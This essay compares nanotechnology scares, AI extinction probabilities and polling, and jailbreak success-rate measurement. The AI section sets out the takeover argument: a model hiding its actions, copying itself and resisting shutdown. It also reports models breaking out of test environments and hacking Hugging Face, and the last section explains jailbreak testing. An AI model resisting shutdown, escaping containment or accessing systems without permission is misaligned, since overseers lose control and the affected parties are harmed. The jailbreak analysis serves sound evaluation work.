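In 2003, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many participants at a workshop that November thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some of the experts there were more concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes (tiny hollow cylinders of carbon), and wanted more research on whether these could harm people in unpredictable ways.

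The final report in July 2004 took the same direction. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) said that a grey goo apocalypse was unlikely. The two academies recommended that the law treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals and require them to pass safety tests, even when the same substance was already on sale in larger pieces. They also wanted "free" nanoparticles banned until researchers knew more.

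Prince Charles's comments changed in a similar way. In 2004, according to Physics World, he compared nanotechnology with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide reached the public without adequate testing, so the comparison fits fears about toxic particles much better than fears about robots consuming the planet.

Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006) wrote in *Governing at the Nanoscale* that concerns which began with grey goo had "taken on a sharper focus" around toxicity and regulation. But nobody had discovered a connection between grey goo and toxicity. The two claims have almost nothing in common except the size of the objects, since a particle can be poisonous whether or not anyone can build an assembler.

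Toxicity had practical advantages as a subject of debate. The particles were already in shops, laboratories could measure their effects on cells or animals, and regulators could add them to existing rules on chemicals. Scientists who thought Drexler's machines were nonsense could take particles seriously without conceding anything to him. In a special journal issue, *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (Schummer and Baird, 2004), the French philosophers Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum accepted that most existing products raised questions of toxicity. But they worried more about something toxicologists could not test, the ambition to create complex processes that their makers could not control.

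Campaigners also gained from the change. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group critical of large companies, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had commissioned the study to "park" the controversy but that the result had vindicated the critics. Sainsbury's motive is hard to confirm from an opponent's account, but two respected academies had now endorsed one of the campaigners' concerns, which they had never done for grey goo.

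*From Bio to Nano* gives a reason to be wary of this success. It describes how British regulators assessed genetically modified crops one at a time for risks to health and the environment. The process did not consider other worries, such as corporate control of food, so arguments over safety came to stand in for them, and the scientists on the advisory committee were drawn into a political fight. The committee's former chairman told the researchers that the government wanted a system that "relieved them of having to make decisions".

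Morris, who directed the Environmental Protection Agency's nanotechnology programme, saw the same pattern in American nanotechnology policy. He argued that official debate had shrunk to hazards and exposures, leaving out ethics and the question of who would gain and who would bear the risk. He also notes that tens of thousands of chemicals are on sale after minimal testing, which suggests that regulators often fail to assess even hazards and exposures.

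### The Magic Nano recall

In spring 2006, nearly 100 people reported falling ill after using Magic Nano, a German aerosol spray for sealing glass and ceramics, and six went to hospital with breathing problems. Morris calls it the first reported case of human injury allegedly linked to nanotechnology.

The ETC Group issued a statement on 7 April, arguing in its title that the product's recall underscored the need for a moratorium. The American technology press picked up the story three days later. It was the kind of small accident to which people attach a large meaning. Critics had warned that companies were selling untested particles, and a product with "nano" in its name had apparently put people in hospital.

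On 26 May the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment announced that nanoparticles had not caused the illnesses, as the spray did not contain any. The institute accepted that sealing sprays had triggered the health problems, but people had wrongly inferred from the product's name that nanoparticles were the cause.

That September, Morris attended a hearing in Washington where witnesses told the House Committee on Science which risks of nanotechnology needed research. During the hearing, he answered emails on his phone about campaign groups that were still citing Magic Nano in support of a moratorium, nearly four months after the institute had published its finding.

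The Magic Nano episode resembles a test in which a hazard is removed to see whether the opposition ends. The German finding removed the evidence, but campaigners still demanded a moratorium. However, the ETC Group had called for one three years before anybody fell ill, arguing that nobody had set safety standards for nanomaterials, and the finding did not supply any. The campaigners were wrong to keep using the case, but their continued demand is weak evidence that toxicity represented some other concern, because their argument about missing standards did not depend on Magic Nano. The finding also did not show that other products were safe.

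### Did the public share the fear?

In a survey of about 1,000 British adults for the 2004 study, only 29% said they had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer some definition. Among those who could define it, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse. Macnaghten (2010), in *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making*, cites surveys from the United States and the rest of Europe that also found little knowledge, and suggests that people who gave favourable answers may have been reacting mainly to the word "technology".

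Some researchers expected support for nanotechnology to grow as people learned more about it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. They first measured each person's cultural outlook, using questions based on the theory of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky. Some people favoured equality and collective responsibility, while others favoured established authority and self-reliance. All participants then read a brief description of nanotechnology, and a randomly chosen group also read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks.

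Among people who saw only the description, cultural outlook made little difference to whether they thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Reading the balanced account divided people by outlook instead of reassuring them. Those who favoured authority and self-reliance became more positive, and those who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more negative.

The information caused the split, but the experiment does not show that the second group was using particle risks to complain about corporate power. Someone who trusts companies to test their products and someone who doesn't can read the same sentence about untested particles and sincerely reach different estimates of the danger. The experiment does suggest how the debate about toxicity might have divided political camps if most people had paid attention to it.

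Discussion groups give a better idea of what people might have said. In late summer 2005 Macnaghten and his colleagues brought together five groups in Manchester and London, including professional men, women in business and mothers of school-age children. Each group met twice for two hours. Between meetings, participants looked up nanotechnology, talked to friends about it and kept a journal. The researchers showed them three views of the technology: as a source of useful breakthroughs, a way to transcend human limits, and something that might run dangerously out of control.

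The conversations tended to follow the same course. People started out knowing nothing about nanotechnology, were surprised by how much governments and companies were spending on it, and became enthusiastic about its medical uses. Then they grew uneasy about unexpected problems, and finally doubted that anyone could govern the technology for the common good. They expected powerful organisations to set its pace and direction while the public was "kept in the dark".

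Toxicity was a real part of these fears. At their first meeting, the mothers had liked the sound of a better anti-wrinkle cream. After hearing that scientists were unsure whether the particles were safe, one of them said she wouldn't touch it "with a barge pole" and suggested keeping such creams off the market until somebody knew more. "There's too much money in it I think," another mother replied. The conversation had quickly moved from what a particle might do to their skin to why nobody would stop a company from selling it, and both seem to have worried them.

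For the groups, the researchers chose people who were active in their communities, introduced the idea of technology out of control themselves, and encouraged discussion of the motives behind the research. Macnaghten defends this as a way to see how people respond to the views they would meet in a real debate. The groups therefore show which concerns people can develop once asked to think about nanotechnology, but not how many people already held those concerns.

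The Dutch scholar of science Arie Rip thought much of the expected public hostility existed mainly in the minds of experts. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he argued that scientists and officials had untested theories about the public. They believed that excitement about a new technology naturally turns to disgust, and they pointed to genetically modified food as proof. Rip called their fear of a fearful public "nanophobia-phobia".

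Smalley worried about losing public support at a time when most of the public had no opinion on nanotechnology. Joachim Schummer, an editor of the 2004 journal issue, argued in it that the interaction between groups interested in nanotechnology could lead to a major backlash against science. Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon found that avoiding "the next GM" had become a standard aim. They finished their project by bringing together 12 nanoscientists and 12 members of the discussion groups for a day at the Natural History Museum in London, where the conversation was surprisingly open and positive. One scientist remarked that the other participants had raised the same things he worried about "when I'm not being a scientist".

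The public can turn against a technology after a period of calm. Macnaghten recalls that British discussion groups were deeply ambivalent about genetically modified food in 1996, two years before the controversy began. He thinks the controversy grew partly because officials treated public objections as unreasonable. No comparable revolt against nanotechnology followed. This supports Rip's view, although experts' efforts to avoid a revolt may have helped prevent one.

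### What the fear paid for

Safety research grew quickly in the years after the grey goo headlines. The US government reported that federal agencies spent about $38 million on the environmental, health and safety aspects of nanotechnology in 2006, $48 million in 2007 and $68 million in 2008, or about 2.8%, 3.4% and 4.4% of the federal nanotechnology budget. The true figures were probably lower. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the 119 projects in the 2006 total and found that 22, with about 18% of the money, were not mainly about risks.

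Some of this research found a real hazard. In a 2008 pilot study in *Nature Nanotechnology*, Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring much like the damage from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. The cells that clear foreign matter can swallow a short fibre but not a long one. Because injection bypasses the lungs, the study could not show whether workers would breathe in enough nanotubes to be harmed. But it identified fibre length and shape as specific properties for manufacturers to check. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

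The mistaken fear of grey goo may have brought money for this useful work sooner. In Britain the timing makes that plausible, since the government commissioned the 2004 study during the grey goo headlines. But toxicologists had reasons to study nanotubes that were unrelated to grey goo. They knew what asbestos had done to people's lungs, and companies were starting to sell products containing the new particles. The experts at the 2003 workshop asked for research on nanotubes while their colleagues were dismissing nanorobots.

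Drexler writes that the organisers of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was spending more than a billion dollars a year by 2005, invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing, his own programme, and spent "not one dime" on it. In his account, researchers who worked on particles and coatings wanted to be rid of the nanobot stories and found it easiest to declare the whole idea nonsense. The New Atlantis adds that politicians who voted for the money thought they were paying for something like Drexler's vision. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler complains that the scare also diverted attention from questions about research and international competition.

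He is describing his own exclusion, and funders may simply have agreed with Smalley that the machines would not work. That explanation would be stronger if they had paid for experiments to find out, but the National Research Council was still requesting those in 2006. The lack of experiments also left the risk of grey goo poorly understood, because testing whether assemblers were feasible would also have shown whether anyone needed to worry about it.

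The National Science Foundation did put some money into questions about power and purpose, through two university centres on nanotechnology in society, in Arizona and California. Morris had the impression that their researchers mostly used nanotechnology as a case study for broader academic questions. Macnaghten, writing in the same year, found that the concerns people had raised in his groups were still marginal to policy.

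## Extinction probabilities: one number for many fears

Grey goo was a fear of machines that nobody could stop. People have a similar fear of AI and often express it as a percentage, such as a 10% chance of human extinction. That number has come to stand for worries about jobs, corporate power and many other things, as well as extinction.

The technical argument starts from how developers train AI models. They reward outputs that score well instead of writing in a model's goals line by line, so the model may end up pursuing something they never intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off, so a very capable system with the wrong goal might hide what it was doing, copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown. AI systems may also take over designing their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and become more capable faster than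 people can check them. Humanity could then lose control for good, and might die out if the systems used up what people need to live. Eden stressed in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that, in careful versions of the argument, such a system would be indifferent to people and would not need to hate them.

Researchers can check some of these steps. PBS recounts that in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. The final steps are harder to check because nobody can safely experiment with losing control of the world. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control. A probability of extinction is therefore mostly an estimate about systems that don't exist yet.

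### A letter, a statement and a survey

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. The letter did not mention extinction, and its attached research agenda covered unemployment, law and weapons as well as the control of very capable systems.

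Press coverage of AI in this period was much narrower. Eden describes headlines about the end being nigh, talk of a "robot uprising" and articles illustrated with the cyborg from the *Terminator* films. An American think tank called Hawking and Musk "fear-mongering luddites". Hawking had warned in 2014 that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so reporters had not invented the connection between AI and catastrophe. But readers could easily have missed that the signatories had asked for research on several problems, including ordinary ones such as unemployment.

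In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability, date or route to extinction, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

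Numerical estimates of extinction risk came from surveys. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

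The two averages differ because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 14% and 50%, their median would be 5% and their mean 14.4%. A journalist could truthfully report either as the typical researcher's view, though the median fits that description better.

A response rate of 15% leaves room for bias, because people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure such bias, but nobody can know what the other 85% would have answered. The wording also mattered. Respondents who considered extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by *human inability to control* AI gave a median of 10%, which was higher than the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way, even though the specific case cannot be more likely than the general one. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier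 to imagine.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. These answers are good evidence that the worry is common among specialists, but poor evidence about extinction itself, because the question joins two outcomes with "or". A researcher who worries only about everyone dying and another who worries only about people surviving without any say in their future can both answer 10%.

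### How one person can answer 2% or 20%

Suppose a researcher, Ana, thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2036, and an 80% chance by 2100. If it is built, she thinks there is a 25% chance that humanity permanently loses control of it and, if that happens, a 20% chance that everyone dies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any disaster follows soon after superintelligence is built, and that the 25% and 20% chances are the same whenever that happens.

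Her chance of extinction by 2036 is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%. Her chance of a lasting loss of control by 2100 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The same beliefs give four other answers:

| | Extinction | Lasting loss of control, whether or not people survive |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 10% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 20% |
| If somebody builds superintelligence | 5% | 25% |

Ana could report any of these probabilities as her p(doom) without changing her mind. If she reports 20%, a colleague who says 20% and means extinction by 2036 appears to agree with her, although he considers that outcome ten times as likely as she does. Another colleague who says 2% and also means extinction by 2036 appears to disagree with Ana, although they consider that outcome equally likely.

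According to Alexander, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend, said there was a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave separate figures for different outcomes: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future in that period. The last figure is close to his 50/50, but a reader who took "doom" to mean that everyone dies would have been badly misled.

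Published lists of estimates hide differences in what people are estimating. Axios gives 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Musk, 10–20% for Hinton, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome. Axios notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton has called such estimates "a wild guess".

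A guess can still be useful, because a government that believed the risk was 10% would have reason to take far more costly precautions than one that believed it was one in a million. But it would need to know which outcome the 10% referred to, and speakers often don't say. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests left about 40% of the definitions in their arguments unstated, compared with 5% of their forecasts.

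### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after about three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure rather than fake, and thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

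The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning. Within a day he replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance of this happening in the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he later clarified that he thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement.

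Hubinger was more precise than most people who give such figures, because he named both the event and the period. Others almost immediately described the event more vaguely. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts Hubinger's number beside Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

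Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within days and later passed 150 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024, and about 1 million for one by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. More senior people had already given much the same warning. Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed, because most Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, and that an availability cascade may explain the rest of the difference.

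The timing fits, but it doesn't show that the people who shared the post were the ones angry about data centres. Those who shared it also had new evidence about the technical claim. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points to an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the company Hugging Face, and to the year's breakthroughs in mathematics. Hubinger's reply mattered too, because a company's head of alignment research rarely agrees in public with someone who has just resigned in protest.

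Some reactions to the extinction claim also raised other grievances. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, told readers that the posts should make them angry. One reader, an artist, replied that nobody had voted for humanity to be erased or for artists' work to be stolen, and added, "I don't remember voting for data centers." In all three cases, she objected that nobody had asked her. The extinction claim gave her an occasion to raise the other two complaints, but it didn't hide them, since she stated each one openly.

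Politicians did something similar. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet hostile to the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, describes a video in which he moved from the danger to the distribution of AI companies' profits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's message as all the fears that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. This describes the response perceptively but is a weak answer to Coxon, because he had made a specific claim about self-improving AI and Michael's department was in a court dispute with Anthropic at the time.

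### Alarm, blunder or marketing?

People disagreed about how to interpret Hubinger's statement, and many took it as an alarm. Axios observes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders compare it with the odds they would accept from a plane or a drug. It likens the statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair if Hubinger meant his number literally, and he gave every sign that he did.

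Others saw the warning as a blunder. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the warning might complicate the sale. David Sacks, who chaired President Trump's council of science advisers, said the offering must wait until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims.

Critics of the companies suspected that the warnings were marketing. In their view, saying a product could kill everyone also made it sound capable enough to run a business, and frightened governments might pass rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that companies invite this suspicion when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

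Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. More broadly, Alexander points out that academics with no company ties express the same fear, and that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell shares. It doesn't rule out that they profit from it, or that their marketing staff are happy to let researchers talk about it.

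In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, joined a public attack on his company. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. The announcement came just before Anthropic's share sale, so the Center is unlikely to have been trying to help the company sell shares. The accusation also states both a fear about power and a technical risk claim.

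In a letter quoted by City AM, the former British Treasury minister Darren Jones described a debate that ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and wrote: "Either way, governments must now step in". His demand did not depend on whether the claim was true, which is one sign that the claim was standing in for wider fears. But the demand is also defensible, since a government has one reason to act if companies are endangering the public and another if they are misleading investors.

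### What pollsters asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned, reports that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Earlier that summer, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. The two results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

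The number falls further when people compare AI with other dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people chose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% included robots or AI. Democrats chose AI less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), but 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Two more results appeared within days of each other that September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Common Dreams put another figure in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is more useful for tracking change over time because it compares answers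 from 2023 and 2026.

| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens | Up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose robots or AI; 55% chose nuclear war |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026; 2,177 US adult citizens | Concern that *a technology* will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
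| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct; top two issues | 27% likely; 6% named AI as a top-two issue |
| Common Dreams | Reported 16 September 2026; Americans | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
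| YouGov | 2023 and 2026; US liberals and conservatives | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals rose from 42% to 61%; conservatives went from 45% to 44% |

Most of the increase in the results column, from 16% to 73% in 13 months, comes from differences in the questions rather than growing fear of extinction. The polls also do not clearly show that the September episode changed people's overall view of AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

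### Stand-in, or sincere belief at low priority?

The shift among liberals is the best polling evidence that something besides the technical argument affects people's answers. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of progress in AI, but only liberals became more worried. Their growing concern may express distrust of technology companies or of the politicians close to them. It may also reflect which experts each side trusts. Kahan's volunteers similarly read the same account of nanotechnology and reached opposite conclusions. In that case liberals could sincerely fear extinction for partly political reasons.

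Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Many people who tell a pollster that they fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists, governments or companies, while a researcher who gives a p(doom) is often thinking of a machine that nobody controls. This gives some support to the view that extinction claims stand in for wider fears, since the public's fear seems to be largely about power. But a terrorist using AI to design a virus that could kill a great many people is also a specific danger that experts can study.

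In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That figure alone doesn't show that distrust causes the fear of extinction. The distrust may be a sensible response to executives who say their product could be catastrophic and continue to build it.

The Argument's results suggest that people sincerely believe AI is likely to cause human extinction but give the issue low priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. About another 2% thought it likely and did name AI, which is roughly 7% of everyone who thought extinction likely. Among other voters, about 5% named AI. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap between the two groups may be somewhat larger or may not exist, but believing that extinction is likely seems to have had little effect on people's priorities.

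Few voters ranked AI highly, which counts against an intense fear of extinction and also against some other intense fear of AI that people express by talking about extinction. Someone using the extinction claim to express strong anger about automation or corporate power should also rank AI highly, unless they filed their worry under the economy. Voters in the same poll also opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives.

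The actions people favor also suggest moderate concern more than panic. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. A pollster could test whether the number itself matters to people by telling some that experts put the risk at 1% and others that experts put it at 20%.

### Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

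The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has given the best-known version of the view that fears about AI stand in for other fears. In a 2017 essay, he argued that a superintelligence pursuing one goal regardless of the harm closely resembles a company pursuing growth in the same way, and that technology executives were imagining a machine that behaved like them. In a 2021 interview, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism and how it will use technology against people.

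Polls give Chiang's view some support, since people distrust AI companies and worry more about human users than about autonomous machines. In March 2026, 70% of Americans also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But it applies less well to the specialists who estimate the probability of extinction. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about extinction in podcast interviews and found that speakers differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yampolskiy and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, for example, both considered extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly capable systems would arrive and whether people could recover from mistakes. The study covers only what guests chose to say on one podcast, so it can't rule out motives they kept to themselves.

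Capitalism is also part of the technical argument. Coxon told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". If he is right, commercial competition raises the probability of losing control, and a person can fear both capitalism and loss of control without confusing them. We could separate the fears by asking people about a superintelligence that a government builds without competitors or shareholders. Somebody who fears only capitalism should be much less worried by that project, while somebody convinced by the technical argument should still want to know how the government plans to control the machine.

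Other critics call talk of extinction a distraction. In March 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors replied to an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. They argued that hypothetical dangers distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. Their criticism can mean that companies talk about extinction in order to distract people, or that the talk distracts people whatever the speakers intend. Alexander's evidence about Amodei's early warnings counts heavily against the first claim but has no bearing on the second, which depends on whether attention to extinction draws attention away from other harms.

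Some sceptics reject the number without looking for a hidden motive. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the chance of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or disasters involving biology. He complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, though he credits Hubinger with being clear. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worries about cyberattacks and disinformation but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing every human. Both men's p(doom) would be close to that of people who see no serious danger in AI.

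Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object more fundamentally that those who warn of doom have no standard argument or agreed text that a critic could answer. They work at the AI company Mechanize and were responding to people who told them their work would destroy the world, so they had an interest in the outcome. Still, a technical risk claim needs reasoning that experts can check, which a bare percentage doesn't provide. The argument about training, shutdown and self-improvement at least partly meets this need, because critics can dispute its steps one at a time, as LeCun does.

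Hubinger, Marks and Coxon insist that they mean the claim literally, though their sincerity doesn't make them right. Lambert, who knows many such researchers, thinks that working among people who share these views distorts their forecasts, but he grants that they have predicted AI's progress better than he did. Taking them literally at least means answering the claim they made. Newport instead told his readers that Hubinger was probably talking about unsupervised agents like those behind the summer's hacking incidents, and that companies could simply stop building these. Hubinger had explicitly said that he was concerned about future superintelligence, not current models.

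Some people who work to reduce the risk want to drop the term p(doom). They argue that it is ambiguous, that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that attaching an unfamiliar kind of number to an unfamiliar claim makes both easy to dismiss. Using the term has also come to mark someone as part of the movement. Its members share their figures to start conversations, while opponents dismiss them all as "doomers". Coxon himself told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly".

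Ordinary words, unlike numbers, leave the probability vague. Two people can agree that AI is "risky" when one means a 1% chance and the other a 50% chance. A speaker can avoid this vagueness, and the ambiguity of a bare number, by stating the number with the event, the date and any condition. Ana would have to do this before anyone could tell whether her 20% was alarming. Such detail would settle many arguments between researchers but would help public debate less, because Hubinger named an event and a date, and readers still took his sentence as a confession, a sales pitch or a reason to talk about data centres.

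## Jailbreaks: a test result read as a verdict on control

A jailbreak happens when a user gets a model to produce an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike an extinction probability, which is a judgement about the future, a jailbreak has already happened, and anyone can post a screenshot of it. It is strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, but people have also taken jailbreaks as evidence that a chatbot has a hidden self, that Chinese AI is a menace, or that a company cannot be trusted.

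### What the success rate counts

Testers usually start with a list of requests that a model ought to refuse and try to get answers to them. A person or another AI model, called the judge, decides which attempts worked, and the attack success rate is the share that did. Suppose the safeguards fail on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that they hold 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one failure is

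1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If a model blocks 98% of attacks, a tester who makes 35 independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The developer's figure can therefore be accurate even if a tester breaks the model in an afternoon.

The 87% depends on the attempts being independent. If the model always answers two of the 100 requests on a list and never answers the other 98, its average failure rate is still 2%, but repeating one of those 98 requests will never work. A reported rate of 2% is therefore compatible with anything from a 2% to an 87% chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request will succeed. Developers can also watch for repeated attempts and close the account before the hundredth.

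Researchers themselves sometimes compare success rates that count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published contest in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack's result for each request was chosen from 392 answers, while the older attack's came from a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 of them will include at least one success about 98% of the time. In another experiment, they sent Llama 2, an older model from Meta, a list of undisguised requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though it used a different judge.

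The requests used in a test may also be poorly chosen. One list of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Ten requests about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, and the list's creators presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues thought answering would clearly break that policy in only one of the ten cases.

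Judges make mistakes too, and these matter most when real failures are rare. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge correctly recognises a share *t* of the successes but wrongly counts a share *f* of the failed attacks as successes, the expected result is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

If 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes will report a rate of about 6.7%, more than three times the real figure. Judges also make more mistakes with some models than with others. One team found that its judges often marked a safe pattern in Claude 2.1's responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

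*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that choices about attempts, scoring and judges can change the conclusions researchers draw from the same set of tests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It accepts that a single rate isn't wrong, but recommends that researchers also publish the spread of results across versions of an attack.

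### From a bypass to a harm

A forbidden answer does no physical harm until somebody acts on it. It first has to be correct, which many judges never check because they count anything other than a refusal as a success. It also has to tell people something they couldn't easily find elsewhere and reach someone with the skill, materials and desire to use it.

Suppose that 87% of persistent users get an answer, half of those answers are correct, a tenth of the correct ones contain anything new, and one in 100 of the people who receive something new could and would use it to do harm. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.04% of persistent users. The figures are invented, but they show how much lower the probability of harm can be than the attack success rate. Even a probability this small can matter, because a million persistent users would include about 435 people who could and would do harm.

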